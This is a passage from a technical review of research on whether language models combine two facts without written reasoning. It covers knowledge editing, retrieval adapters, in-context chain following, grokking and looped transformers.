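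An editing method can also raise the average score without improving on bridge questions. *CaKE* (2025) fine-tunes the model on practice questions that another language model writes about each new fact. In its example, the citizenship of the baseball player Eddie Mathews changes from the United States to the United Kingdom, and the expected answer is "London". The paper reports gains wherever the edited fact appears in the chain. In the later comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, CaKE raised the overall score from 71% to 75%, but it got 27% of bridge questions right, compared with 30% for plain fine-tuning. On RippleEdits, it raised the score from 76% to 96% on answer questions, of which there were only 25, and from 30% to 31% on the 572 bridge questions. The paper that made this comparison proposes a rival method, but it followed CaKE's official protocol.

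High scores on answer questions may not show composition either. After fine-tuning on one new fact, Qwen2.5-7B still answered correctly for only 42% of other subjects with the same relation. If the model has started saying "Japan" whenever a question is about citizenship, it will get the question about the competition winner right without identifying her. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect with ROME, which made GPT-J favor the edited answer regardless of the question. Asking the same question about a different winner would reveal this shortcut.

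### Where in the network the edit goes

Methods that edit early layers fail on the opposite kind of question. He and colleagues applied ROME to GPT-J at different depths and measured two-hop accuracy:

| Layer edited | Bridge questions | Answer questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% |

In a bridge question, the prompt names the subject of the edited fact, so an edit in an early layer can act on the name immediately and leave the second lookup to later layers. In an answer question, the subject of the edited fact is the bridge entity, here the competition winner, and layer 5 has already run by the time the model finds it. The layer-order version of the handoff explanation predicts this difference.

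Moving the edit to a later layer also makes it less reliable when the question is reworded. When He and colleagues reworded the question about the edited fact alone, accuracy for facts used in bridge questions fell from 92.5% with edits at layer 5 to 31.7% at layer 20. This partly explains the low scores at layer 20. Writing each fact into six layers helped more, raising the average over both kinds of question from 16.1% to 31.6%, with 39.8% on answer questions alone.

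The average over both kinds falls slowly, from 16.1% for edits at layer 5 to 14.6% at layer 10 and 11.6% at layer 15. The average alone does not show that the two scores move in opposite directions.

### What editing methods reached in 2025 and 2026

The comparison in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* includes several newer methods. The self-distillation method has the model write multi-hop questions about the new item and answer them with the new fact in its prompt, and then trains it on those answers. BRACE uses the same descriptive phrases for the bridge entity in the training sentences for both facts. AlphaEdit, like ROME, writes into MLPs at the subject's name, with a constraint meant to protect other knowledge. The results on Qwen2.5-7B, with immediate answers, were:

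| Method | All two-hop questions | Bridge questions | Same relation, other subjects | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 71% | 30% | 42% | 83% |
| CaKE | 75% | 27% | 39% | 82% |
| Self-distillation | 70% | 34% | 43% | 79% |
| BRACE | 59% | 36% | 48% | 81% |
| AlphaEdit | 19% | 53% | 98% | 99% |

(The last two columns show how many of the questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit it still got right. The bridge column uses a separate set of 213 questions.)

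The unedited model got 54% on the same bridge chains with their original facts. AlphaEdit nearly matches that, so an edited fact can serve as the first hop about as well as one learned in pretraining. But AlphaEdit scores only 19% overall because it does poorly on answer questions, getting 9% right when only the second fact was new. The other methods in the table are weak on bridge questions instead, and none gets much more than a third of them right. The paper's own method does better on both kinds by training the hidden state at the bridge. Without it, a larger model helps only a little. At 14 billion parameters, fine-tuning reached 38% on bridge questions and CaKE 42%, while the unedited model reached 61%.

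In 25 to 56% of their mistakes on bridge questions, models edited by fine-tuning or CaKE gave the bridge as the answer, such as "Japan" when asked for a head of state. In another example, the edit changed Iwakura Tomomi's citizenship to New Zealand. When asked for the head of government of his country, the fine-tuned model replied that he was "also a citizen of New Zealand".

### The same passages as text or as adapters

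Updates often arrive as whole documents. A common way to handle them is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for relevant passages and puts them in the prompt. Parametric retrieval augmentation instead turns each passage into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the system adds to the model before it answers. Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared the two on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, datasets whose questions need facts from several Wikipedia passages. They gave the models the correct passages, so search errors could not affect the results. They had the model write one new version of each passage and three question-answer pairs, then trained the passage's adapter on that text.

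They also wrote 600 questions about news articles from 2025, which the models could not have seen in training. Half need one fact and half need several. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

| What the model received | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | News, one fact | News, several facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 25.0% | 20.3% | 13.7% | 18.0% |
| Passages as text | 57.0% | 67.3% | 74.0% | 65.7% |
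| Passages as adapters | 30.7% | 32.3% | 21.7% | 19.0% |
| Both | 64.0% | 80.7% | 80.0% | 74.3% |

The same passages helped much more as text in the prompt than as adapters. But the adapters also did badly on news questions that need only one fact, so most of the gap on the multi-hop datasets probably comes from facts that the adapters failed to store properly. A test of composition would have to keep only the questions whose individual facts the model could recall from the adapter.

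The model did best when it had both the passage in its prompt and an adapter for that passage. Tang and colleagues suspected that the adapters might only teach the model the format of question answering, so they added a general adapter, trained on questions from many documents, to the text-only condition. The combination still did better in five of six comparisons across three models. They think that the adapters store the gist of a passage, which helps the model find and connect the details in the text.

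Earlier work had reported that adapters beat text on several multi-hop datasets. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, which penalized long answers. In one of their examples, text and the adapter both produced the correct answer, that a singer had fractured her nose, but the longer answer from text scored 0.33 out of 1 and the two-word answer from the adapter scored 1. Tang and colleagues instead had a larger model judge whether each answer was correct, and its judgments matched those of human judges on 96.7% of a sample.

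### Stored facts about a user

A personal assistant has to remember facts about its user that nobody else would have written down. *User as Engram* (Li, 2026) stored such facts in a memory table built into a 1.2-billion-parameter language model. At each position, a fixed formula turns the last few tokens into addresses in the table, and the model adds the contents of those rows to the residual stream. To store "my doctor is Patel", the experimenter writes to the rows whose addresses the formula computes from "my doctor is".

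Li stored 63 pairs of facts, such as "my doctor is Patel" and "Patel works at Globex", and asked questions like "Where does my doctor work?" The model recalled the individual facts 99.2% of the time. It answered 90.6% of questions correctly when the question ended in the same words as the second stored fact. When it had to link the two facts itself, it answered 12.9% correctly (4 of 31), which is close to chance.

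The 90.6% doesn't show composition, because the table supplies "Globex" whenever the last words of the question point to its row, even if the model hasn't worked out who the doctor is. The 12.9% follows from the design. The table responds only to words in the text, so if the model has worked out "Patel" only as a hidden state, the name can't retrieve any row. Ordinary weights don't have this restriction, so we can't infer much from this result about facts from pretraining.

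Li's other results suggest that some of the missing ability can be trained. On indirect questions, such as where the user should go for a heart check-up, the memory table alone got 23% right. An adapter trained on each user's facts got 6%, although it recalled 99% of those facts when asked directly. Li then trained one adapter, shared by all users, to reason from facts about other people written in its prompt. Adding this adapter to the memory table raised the score to 44%.

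In *Atoms, Not Knowledge*, Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with 50 invented chains in the memory table of a 124-million-parameter model. The model recalled 47% of first facts and 54% of second facts, and answered 26% of two-hop questions. They conclude that stored facts don't combine, because 26% is about what you get by multiplying the two recall rates (25%). This doesn't follow, because a model that combined the facts every time it recalled both would also score about 25%. Two other findings support their conclusion better. The model gave one of the stored answers 15% of the time even when the question paired a subject with the wrong relation, so some of the 26% may be accidental. Naming the intermediate item in the prompt also raised accuracy by 28 points.

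### Damage to other knowledge

These tests are close to practice because developers and assistants have to add new facts to models that already know a great deal. Putting a fact in the prompt leaves the weights unchanged, but editing the weights can change unrelated answers. The six-layer edits by He and colleagues doubled two-hop accuracy, but they also cut the share of neighboring facts that survived from 76.3% to 17.0% and made the model's text much more repetitive. In Li's small model, an adapter trained on one user's facts more than tripled the loss on unrelated text. In larger models trained to follow instructions, the adapters made indirect recall worse for at most 20% of users, compared with 85% in the small model.

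A model may fail a two-hop question after an edit because the edit broke the other fact, which complicates the comparison with the prompt. The figures from He and colleagues allow a rough check. After edits at layer 5 for bridge questions, GPT-J answered 92.5% of questions about the new fact and 90.8% about the unedited one. If the errors are independent, it could answer both correctly about 84% of the time, but it answered only 28.3% of the two-hop questions. For answer questions, the same calculation gives about 60%, but the actual score was 3.9%. Damage to single facts therefore explains only a small part of these failures. GPT-J's weakness at combining facts before any edit explains more, since it answered only 40.5% of MQuAKE's questions when it could recall every fact they required.

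Even a successful weight edit may leave traces of the old fact. In the skater's case, "Russia" may still influence the hidden state that the second lookup uses, although the model says "Japan" when asked directly. When the new fact is in the prompt, the old one is also still in the weights, but the prompt spells out the new name. Tang and colleagues tested this kind of conflict with passages that contradict what the models learned in pretraining. The models followed the passages more often with adapters than with the question alone, more often still with the text in the prompt, and most often with both.

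Keeping updates in text also has limits. Li's small model didn't benefit from having exactly the right facts in its prompt, because it had never learned to use such a list. The system also has to find the right facts first. Li's search retrieved everything a question needed 62% of the time with 34 stored facts, and 9% with 1,000.

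## Small transformers that combine facts from the prompt

A transformer has to learn to use the facts in its prompt, as the case of Li's small model suggests. Yet experimenters often treat the prompt as the easy condition, which shows what a model can do when it doesn't have to recall the facts. Researchers can watch a transformer learn to combine facts from its prompt by training it from scratch.

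### One short prompt, three layers

Guo and colleagues trained a transformer with three layers and one attention head per layer. Each prompt contains five two-hop chains and a query. A chain has two links, A → B and B → C, each written as a pair of neighboring tokens. The query is one chain's A, and the correct answer is that chain's C. Links from different chains appear in mixed order, but each chain's first link comes before its second. The experimenters assigned tokens from a vocabulary of 30 afresh for every prompt, so the weights could not store which token leads to which.

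A shorter prompt with two chains shows how the trained model finds the answer:

Ana Ben / Dov Eve / Ben Cal / Eve Fay / Ana

Here "Ana Ben" means that Ana reports to Ben, and the final "Ana" asks for her boss's boss, who is Cal. (The slashes are only for readability.)

Layer 1 copies the first name in each pair onto the second. It does this by position, with each second name attending to the token just before it. The copying has to go in this direction because a position can't attend to later ones.

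In layer 2, the final "Ana" looks for a position that carries a copy of "Ana". It finds Ben and copies that name into its own hidden state. In layer 3, it looks for a position that carries a copy of "Ben", finds Cal, and outputs that name. The table shows what each position holds in addition to its own name:

| | Ben | Eve | Cal | Fay | Ana (query) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 1 | Ana | Dov | Ben | Eve | – |
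| After layer 2 | Ana | Dov | Ben | Eve | Ben |
| After layer 3 | Ana | Dov | Ben | Eve | Ben, Cal |

Guo and colleagues call this the sequential query mechanism. It avoids both problems that the handoff explanation describes for stored facts, because layer 3 compares two copies of the same written name and the links stay available to every layer after the first.

### Guessing first, then a sudden switch

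For about 400 training steps the model improved slowly, and by the end of that phase it gave the correct end and each of the four wrong ends about the same probability. Then, around step 800, its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%.

In the slow phase, the model had learned to answer with the end of some chain rather than a bridge entity. It could tell them apart because a bridge entity appears as the second name in one pair and the first name in another, whereas an end appears only as a second name. In layer 2, each second name attends equally to all the first names before it. In layer 3, the query attends equally to all the second names, and each second name raises its own score and lowers the scores of the first names before it.

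In the example, Ben's score goes up at Ben's own position and down at Cal and Fay, because "Ben" has appeared as a first name before both. Eve's score goes up once and down once, at Fay. Only Cal's and Fay's scores go up without also going down, so the model picks one of them at random. It would do the same if the query were "Dov", because the procedure doesn't depend on the query.

Guo and colleagues checked this with the logit lens at step 400. The information the query read from an end token raised that token's score by 7.14. It lowered the scores of earlier bridge entities by 1.55 and changed the scores of later ones by only 0.02. The model was therefore using the order of names in the prompt, not something it had memorized about particular names.

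### A model with three parameters

Guo and colleagues proposed that the guessing mechanism causes the slow early progress and that the sequential query mechanism causes the jump. To test this, they simulated the sequential mechanism alone, using three numbers. α is the strength of the copying in layer 1, β the strength of the search for the bridge entity in layer 2, and γ the strength of the search for the end in layer 3. If an item has score u and M other items have score zero, the item's share of the attention is

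S(u, M) = eᵘ / (eᵘ + M)

The three steps then depend on each other as follows:

w₁ = S(α, N)

w₂ = S(β × w₁, 2N)

w₃ = S(γ × w₁ × w₂, 2N)

loss = −log S(30 × w₃, V)

Here w₁ is how much of each first name reaches its partner, w₂ is how much of the bridge entity reaches the query, and w₃ is how much of the end reaches the output. V is the vocabulary size, 30, and N is the prompt length, 23. When all three parameters are zero, w₁ is 1/24 and w₂ is 1/47. At that point the model multiplies γ by less than 0.001, so increasing γ does almost nothing until the other two steps start to work. As each step improves, the others matter more, which would explain why the model improves all at once.

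When Guo and colleagues trained this simulation, its loss stayed flat for about 1,000 steps and then dropped suddenly as all three parameters rose together. Without the guessing mechanism, the early progress disappeared but the sudden improvement remained. This is good evidence that the sequential mechanism is enough to produce one. It is weaker evidence about the transformer itself, because they wrote the mechanism into the simulation by hand and did not remove guessing from the real network.

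### Shortcuts that survive training

A larger network also relied on shortcuts for part of its training. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on 450,000 short programs with lines such as "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q". The last line names a variable, up to four links away from a number, whose value the model must predict. Each program also contains irrelevant chains, some of which branch off the relevant one.

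In the first 800 steps, the model learned only that the answer is a digit, and it was right about 12% of the time. Its accuracy then rose to 56%, mostly because it answered with the number on the first or second line. This works fairly often because long chains tend to start near the top of a program. The model learned to follow the chains only after that, and it ended with over 99.9% accuracy.

Wu and colleagues then used activation patching to trace how the starting number reaches the answer. In many programs it moved along the chain, from "b = 8" to the "b" in "q = b" and then to the "q" in "z = q". Unlike Guo and colleagues' model, this one combined some links before it reached the question. But when the starting number was on the first line and the chain had two or more links, layer 1 of the model sent the number directly to the end of the program. So the model still used the old shortcut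 and followed chains only when the shortcut didn't work. Even a nearly perfect score on facts in the prompt doesn't prove that the model combines them every time.

### How many layers a chain needs

The sequential mechanism uses one layer to copy names and one more for each hop, so a chain of k hops takes k + 1 layers. This is wasteful, because only the query does any searching. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, prove that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough, even with one attention head per layer. (The brackets mean rounding down.)

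They do this by having every position search at the same time. Once each position holds the item one step along its chain, it can read from that item's position and get the item two steps along. The next layer reaches four steps, and the one after that reaches eight. In the example about Ana, Cal's position holds a copy of "Ben". In layer 2, it can read from Ben's position, which holds a copy of "Ana". Cal's position then holds "Ana" too, so the query can find Cal directly in layer 3.

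| Hops | Layers, one hop at a time | Layers, with doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 8 | 9 | 5 |
| 16 | 17 | 6 |

Sanford and colleagues also show that the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to log k unless the network is very wide. This proof relies on a well-known but unproven conjecture about how many rounds of communication a group of computers needs to tell one large ring from two smaller ones.

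Transformers can learn the faster method through training. Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with two to six layers on sequences of 100 letters. Each hop means finding the last earlier occurrence of a letter and taking the letter after it. Models with four layers could handle up to four hops, those with five layers up to eight, and those with six layers up to 16. Their attention patterns also resembled those in the proof.

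Guo and colleagues note that their model learned to go one hop at a time even though doubling needs fewer layers in theory. But at two hops both methods need three layers, so doubling saved no layers on their task. A test with three or more hops and few layers would show which method a model learns in training.

Doubling requires every intermediate item to have its own place in the text, so that the layers can work on all the links at once. When a question names only the first item, the intermediate items have no such places. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models from scratch to answer questions of two to four hops without written reasoning. They found that as the number of hops increased, the number of layers needed grew linearly and the amount of training data needed grew exponentially.

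### Having enough layers isn't enough

A network may not learn to do everything these bounds allow at its depth. In Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu trained a 12-layer transformer to follow links through a list that filled a context of 2,048 tokens. Even with ideal training data, it could follow only four hops. Twelve layers would be enough for eleven hops at one hop per layer, and for far more with doubling.

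The same network reached two to four times as many hops once Allen-Zhu added what he calls Canon layers, which mix each token's hidden state with those of the three tokens before it and add about 0.5% more parameters. Canon layers save at most one layer of attention, so added depth can't explain a gain this large. Allen-Zhu attributes it to faster learning. His models learned one-hop questions first, then two-hop, then three-hop, and Canon layers sped up this progression. He expects an ordinary transformer would eventually reach similar accuracy with unlimited data and training.

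He also argues that a model can't learn hops by adding new layers on top of finished ones. Training extra layers on a frozen network that can do k − 1 hops fails to add another hop. The frozen layers learned to produce an answer, and their training didn't require them to keep the information that the next hop needs.

Large deployed models have dozens of layers, so a shortage of layers probably doesn't explain why Kimi's scores fell on ImplicitHop's longer chains. It could if a large model uses several layers for each hop, or if it uses some of its layers for other computations. Kimi may instead have had less training on long chains.

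### Llama 2 guesses too

One distractor chain harmed Llama 2 7B's performance to a similar degree on every topic Guo and colleagues tested, including family relations, geography and biology. With up to five chains in the prompt, the model gave the correct end about the same probability as each wrong one. The small transformer had done the same before its switch.

If Llama 2 is at the same stage, a little training should make it switch. Since following a chain doesn't depend on how many other chains are in the prompt, a model that learns to ignore one distractor should also be able to ignore several. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 1,000 prompts, each with one relevant chain and one distractor. The model then gave the right answer with high probability even when the prompt contained five chains.

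Three other models of about the same size did roughly as badly with one distractor. With more distractors, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B favored the right answer more than Llama 2 did, while OLMo 7B did worse. Guo and colleagues think the two stronger models are close to the switch. They base this on the models' answers, not on attention patterns inside them, and a model could split its probability evenly between chains for other reasons. The successful prediction about fine-tuning is harder to explain otherwise, because a model that had only learned to guess better would have done worse with each extra chain.

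### A trillion tokens and a coin toss

Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* tests how much of this skill a model picks up from ordinary text. Allen-Zhu pretrained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens of filtered and partly rewritten web text. Some were transformers, and the others were linear models, which compress the text read so far into a memory of fixed size. He then gave them the birth-year test, in which random guessing among the three years scores 33.3%.

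Nearly all of them scored within five points of that, except the 8-billion-parameter transformers, which got about 50%. If a model guesses whenever it fails to follow the link, a score of 50% means it follows the link about a quarter of the time. With 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text between the statements, the 8-billion-parameter transformers lost most of their advantage.

The models had trouble linking the two facts, not with the format or with reading the prompt. When the prompt directly stated the birth years of five people and asked for one of them, every model trained on a trillion tokens scored at least 99.1%. The two-hop prompt is also only about 100 tokens long, so the models didn't have to search through much text. They weren't weak in general either, since the best 8-billion-parameter transformer matched Llama 3.1 8B's average score on standard benchmarks with a training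 run about a fifteenth as large.

Models trained on less text did no better. In Part 4.1, models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, scored 30 to 36% on the same two-hop test.

Allen-Zhu recommends adding simple two-hop examples to pretraining data well before training reaches a trillion tokens. He argues that such skills are hard to teach after pretraining, citing his earlier experiments on error correction in mathematics and operations on stored knowledge. But those experiments did not test two-hop lookup in the prompt, which Guo and colleagues taught Llama 2 with 1,000 prompts. Llama 2 may have been closer to the switch than Allen-Zhu's models were, or it may have learned to follow only the kinds of links it was fine-tuned on. Fine-tuning Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter transformers on Guo and colleagues' prompts, then giving them the birth-year test, would help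 distinguish these explanations.

### Why deployed models do so much better

The deployed models combined two facts from the prompt without error on ImplicitHop and in Greenblatt's test with repeated tables. Other models guessed between two or three options, but these results may not conflict, because the models and the tests differ in several ways.

Size is one. Among Allen-Zhu's models, only the largest transformers did better than guessing, and the deployed models are much larger. Hong, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models*, found a similar pattern in puzzles such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," where the model has to work out that it should name the capital of the city's country. Gemma 2 27B first identified the country and then the capital. The 2-billion-parameter version was much less accurate and had only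 a weak, noisy version of the same circuit. (This is only a parallel, because the facts about cities came from the weights.)

The models also differ in training. Allen-Zhu tested his models straight after pretraining, whereas deployed models also go through post-training, which usually includes a lot of reasoning practice. Llama 2's improvement after 1,000 prompts suggests that post-training could matter as much as size. The available results don't separate the two effects, because the deployed models are both larger and more thoroughly trained. Giving the same tests to the pretrained and post-trained versions of one model would isolate the effect of post-training.

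The questions also differ in that ImplicitHop's and Greenblatt's spell out each step. The birth-year test only asks when someone was born, and the model has to notice that the prompt answers this indirectly. Guo and colleagues' prompts likewise ask for a species' family without mentioning its genus. So only the two tests with low scores require the model to work out that there are two steps. This difference probably isn't the whole explanation, because Allen-Zhu tried other wordings of his question and the scores stayed close to guessing.

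The kind of link matters for large deployed models too, as their poor scores on the random graph showed.

### The prompt score is not a ceiling

Models have to learn to combine facts in the prompt, and some haven't learned to. A model's score with both facts in the prompt is therefore not necessarily an upper limit on its score on the same questions from memory. Qwen2.5-7B answered 51% of two-hop questions correctly from its pretraining when it completed sentences, although shortcuts may have helped. In Guo and colleagues' test, with two candidates in the prompt, it did little better than chance.

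The large models on ImplicitHop combine two facts perfectly when the prompt states them, so their failures from memory don't come from lacking that skill. A model like Allen-Zhu's could fail from memory because it never learned to combine two facts, because it can't recall them, or because the result of the first lookup arrives in the wrong form. An experimenter can rule out a missing skill only if the same model does well with the facts in the prompt. Balesni and colleagues ran that check on the original Llama 3 8B with ten distractor chains, but accuracy merely above zero doesn't rule out a missing skill.

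A useful check needs several distractor chains and the same question wording as the memory condition. It should be repeated for each new model, because the skill can appear suddenly. Before step 800, the accuracy of Guo and colleagues' model showed little sign of the jump that followed. Developers who rely on models having to write down their reasoning can't assume that a model that only guesses now will still be guessing after a little more training.

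## Small transformers that combine facts from their weights

A small transformer can also learn to combine facts stored in its weights, but this takes much longer and works for only some of the facts. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) found both results in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, using networks trained from scratch on invented facts. Attention can look up a name written in the prompt from any layer, but a stored fact is available only in the layers that hold it, and this difference explains much of what these networks can and can't do.

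### Training far beyond memorization

The invented facts form a random graph of 2,000 entities. Each entity has 20 relations, drawn from a set of 200, and each relation leads to another entity chosen at random, for a total of 40,000 single facts. Every entity and relation is one token. With words in place of the symbols, a single fact looks like "Ana boss Ben", and a two-hop question looks like "Ana boss friend", which the network must complete with the friend of Ana's boss.

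The training data contained all 40,000 single facts, but its two-hop examples used only 38,000 of them, called the composed facts. The other 2,000, called the isolated facts, appeared only on their own. The composed facts form about 720,000 two-hop chains. In the main experiment, the training data included 273,600 of these chains, or 7.2 per composed fact.

The network was an eight-layer transformer with the GPT-2 design. After about 14,000 training steps, it got over 99% of its training data right but had never scored above 9.2% on new chains of composed facts. Wang and colleagues kept training it for about 50 times as long, and its accuracy on new chains rose to nearly 100%. Improvement long after a network has fitted its training data is called grokking. On chains of two isolated facts, accuracy stayed at zero even after 2 million steps.

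How soon grokking happens depends on the number of two-hop examples per fact. With 18 per fact, the network reached 96.7% on new chains before it finished fitting the training data. But those examples covered about 95% of all possible chains, so the network had few left to infer. Making the graph larger at the same ratio made no difference. Larger networks needed fewer steps but showed the same pattern.

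A network that fails at two-hop questions after memorizing its facts may therefore just not have trained long enough. This could partly explain why Kassner and colleagues' BERT model failed on new two-hop facts.

### Two lookups in two halves of the network

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and a form of activation patching on 300 chains to find out how the network answers. For a chain like "Ana boss friend", they patched in states from a similar prompt, such as "Ana teacher friend", and counted how often the answer changed.

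After grokking, the lower layers find Ben and store a representation of him in layer 5 at the position of "boss". They also carry the word "friend" up to layer 5 at its own position. The layers above combine the two and retrieve Ben's friend.

Before grokking, the logit lens could already find Ben in layer 5, but replacing that hidden state had little effect on the answer. The network had apparently memorized the answer to each two-hop example separately, making almost no use of the bridge entity. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, found much the same in a similar network. For chains that began with a composed fact, the logit lens could find the bridge entity 92.1% of the time while the network was still memorizing and couldn't yet combine any facts. So even when a method like the logit lens finds the bridge entity in a hidden state, the model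 may not be using it.

Wang and colleagues think the network switches because following the chain takes less storage. Memorizing every example means storing 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-hop answers, almost 314,000 items. Following the chain takes at most 78,000, with one copy of the single facts in the lower layers and a second copy, in the upper layers, of those that get combined. Training usually includes weight decay, which shrinks the weights and so favors solutions that need less storage. This explains why adding two-hop examples speeds up grokking, since each one is another item to memorize. Stronger weight decay also sped it up, which fits this explanation.

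### Facts that never appeared as a second hop

The same mechanism explains why the network fails on isolated facts. Wang and colleagues found the right bridge entity in layer 5 on the failed chains too, so the first lookup works. The second lookup takes place in the upper layers, and training put no pressure on those layers to store an isolated fact, because the lower layers can answer a single-fact question by themselves.

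If this is right, a network should be able to use an isolated fact when it comes first in a chain but not when it comes second. Wang and colleagues tested only chains in which both facts were isolated, but Ye and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues also tested chains with only one isolated fact. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, an ordinary eight-layer network got more than 80% of chains right when only the first fact was isolated. When the second fact was isolated, it got almost none right, even after 3.5 million training steps.

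Ye and colleagues found that a network could use a fact second in a two-hop question only if the fact had appeared second in training examples. When they removed some facts from the second position in all training examples but left them in the first, the network failed the questions that needed those facts second and did as well as before on the others. Facts that appeared second more often also became usable in that position earlier. The network still learned to answer new chains when the training data contained only two-hop examples and no single facts, though it took longer.

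Zhang and colleagues found that when the network answered a single-fact question, multiplying the hidden state from layer 5 onward by one fixed matrix reproduced the final state almost exactly. For these questions, the upper layers therefore did little more than turn a finished answer into an output. Blocking attention in layers 6 to 8 hardly affected accuracy on single-fact questions but cut accuracy on two-hop questions to almost zero.

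They then taught the isolated facts to the upper layers. They fed the hidden states for an entity and a relation into layer 6 and trained the layers from there up to give the right answer. This took 7,750 steps and less than an hour, compared with 263 hours for the original training. Accuracy on chains with an isolated second fact improved substantially. The new training contained no two-hop examples, so the upper layers had lacked the facts themselves, in a form that matched the hidden states reaching them.

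This account may also explain why the models that Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned did better when the second fact was real. The invented second facts had appeared only on their own, whereas pretraining text probably mentions the creator of Scala in many indirect ways, which would train the upper layers to store that fact. If so, models should fail when the first fact is real and the second is invented, a case Balesni and colleagues didn't test.

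### Comparing two entities instead of following a chain

Wang and colleagues also trained the same kind of network to compare two entities. For example, the network learned that Ana is 30 and Ben is 45, and had to answer that Ana is younger than Ben. There were 1,000 entities with 20 attributes each, such as age, and each attribute had one of 20 values. As before, the training comparisons left out some of the facts, in this case 10%.

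This task also took grokking to learn, but afterwards the network could compare entities using facts it had seen only on their own in training. This works because neither lookup depends on the result of the other. The lower layers retrieve Ana's age at the position of "Ana" and Ben's age at the position of "Ben", and the upper layers only compare the two. The network therefore needs only one copy of each fact, and training on single facts stores that copy in the lower layers, where the comparison needs it.

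Greenblatt found a similar contrast in deployed models, which could add two recalled numbers much more reliably than they could look up the element whose atomic number was the sum.

### Counting the copies

If a network that follows chains stores its facts twice, it should need more parameters than one that can reuse a single copy. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) tested this by measuring how much information networks of different sizes could hold. It relied on an earlier estimate that a transformer can memorize about 2 bits of facts per parameter.

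They invented between 1,000 and 250,000 people, each with 17 relations to other people, such as a boss or a best friend, and four other properties. Picking out one person among 10,000 takes about 13.3 bits, so storing one person's 17 relations takes about 226 bits. The name itself takes about 39 more. Leaving out the four other properties, a network would need roughly the following:

| How the network answers two-hop questions | Bits per person | Parameters for 10,000 people |
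|---|---|---|
| One copy of each fact, used twice | 265 | 1.3 million |
| Two copies of each fact | 490 | 2.5 million |
| A separate memory of every two-hop answer | 3,880 | 19 million |

Johnston and colleagues trained four-layer networks with 250,000 to 15 million parameters and estimated from the remaining errors how much each one had learned. When the networks had to answer immediately, the results fit storing two copies of the facts much better than storing one copy or memorizing each answer separately. When the networks could write out the intermediate person, their capacity came close to what one copy would allow, which makes sense because writing the name lets the network use the same copy again.

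The evidence is indirect because it depends on the estimate of 2 bits per parameter. With the training settings used for the two-hop tests, the networks reached only about 1.6 bits per parameter on single-fact questions. If that is the true limit, the two-hop networks seem to have stored more than they could hold, so they may have stored somewhat fewer than two full copies. Deeper, 12-layer networks gave less consistent results. Johnston and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that read information from hidden states, to look for the bridge entity. The probes did no better on networks that could answer new questions than on networks that had only memorized answers.

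Johnston and colleagues' results conflict in one respect with those of Ye and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues. Johnston and colleagues left particular people, relations or facts out of one position in all the two-hop training questions, then asked questions that needed them there. Without written reasoning, every network failed, even when the missing fact came first in the chain. The networks in the other two experiments eventually learned to use isolated facts as first hops. The reason for the disagreement is unclear. The names in Johnston and colleagues' data consisted of several tokens, which Wang and colleagues found to delay grokking, and many of their networks were close to the limit of what they could store. A few of the smallest never learned to combine facts at all, because they used up their storage on two-hop answers and had none left for the single facts they needed.

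### Running the same layers twice

A looped transformer runs the same layers more than once, so it should need only one copy of each fact. Wang and colleagues tried a simple version whose first four layers shared weights with the last four. The network did learn to combine isolated facts, though more slowly than composed ones.

Zhang and colleagues used the same arrangement and tested it on two network designs, first with symbols and then with sentences based on real Wikidata facts. The looped networks scored as follows:

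| Network and data | Only the first fact isolated | Only the second fact isolated | Both facts isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, symbols | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, symbols | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-style, sentences | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, sentences | 98% | 74% | 62% |

An ordinary network would score almost zero in the last two columns, so looping fixes most of the failure, although accuracy is still well below 100% when both facts are isolated. An appendix reports 60% for the looped GPT-style network in that case, so the 84% may depend on the exact setup.

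In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained four-layer networks on a graph with the same dimensions as Wang and colleagues'. The version that ran its layers once failed completely on isolated facts, as did an ordinary eight-layer network, but every version that repeated its layers learned to combine these facts. Learning took about 7,000 passes through the training data with two loops and about 2,000 with four. Adding loops after training let the networks follow longer chains than any they had trained on, but adding too many made their answers worse.

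Looping works less well when the isolated facts involve entities that never appeared in two-hop examples. In Kohli and colleagues' experiment, only 5% of the facts were isolated, so most entities appeared in many two-hop examples. *DiscoLoop* uses a harder test with two separate graphs of 500 entities, and the two-hop training examples came from only one of them. The looped network scored 71.1% on new chains from that graph and 8.3% on chains from the other.

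Poor storage of the facts can't explain the 8.3%, because the network recalled every fact in one loop, and the logit lens gave the correct bridge entity a probability of almost 1 on both graphs. But the hidden state for the bridge entity pointed in a rather different direction from the vector that represents that entity in the input. Training had never required the network to use entities from the second graph as bridges, so it hadn't aligned the two vectors. Moving the hidden state about halfway toward the input vector raised both scores to nearly 100%, with no further training.

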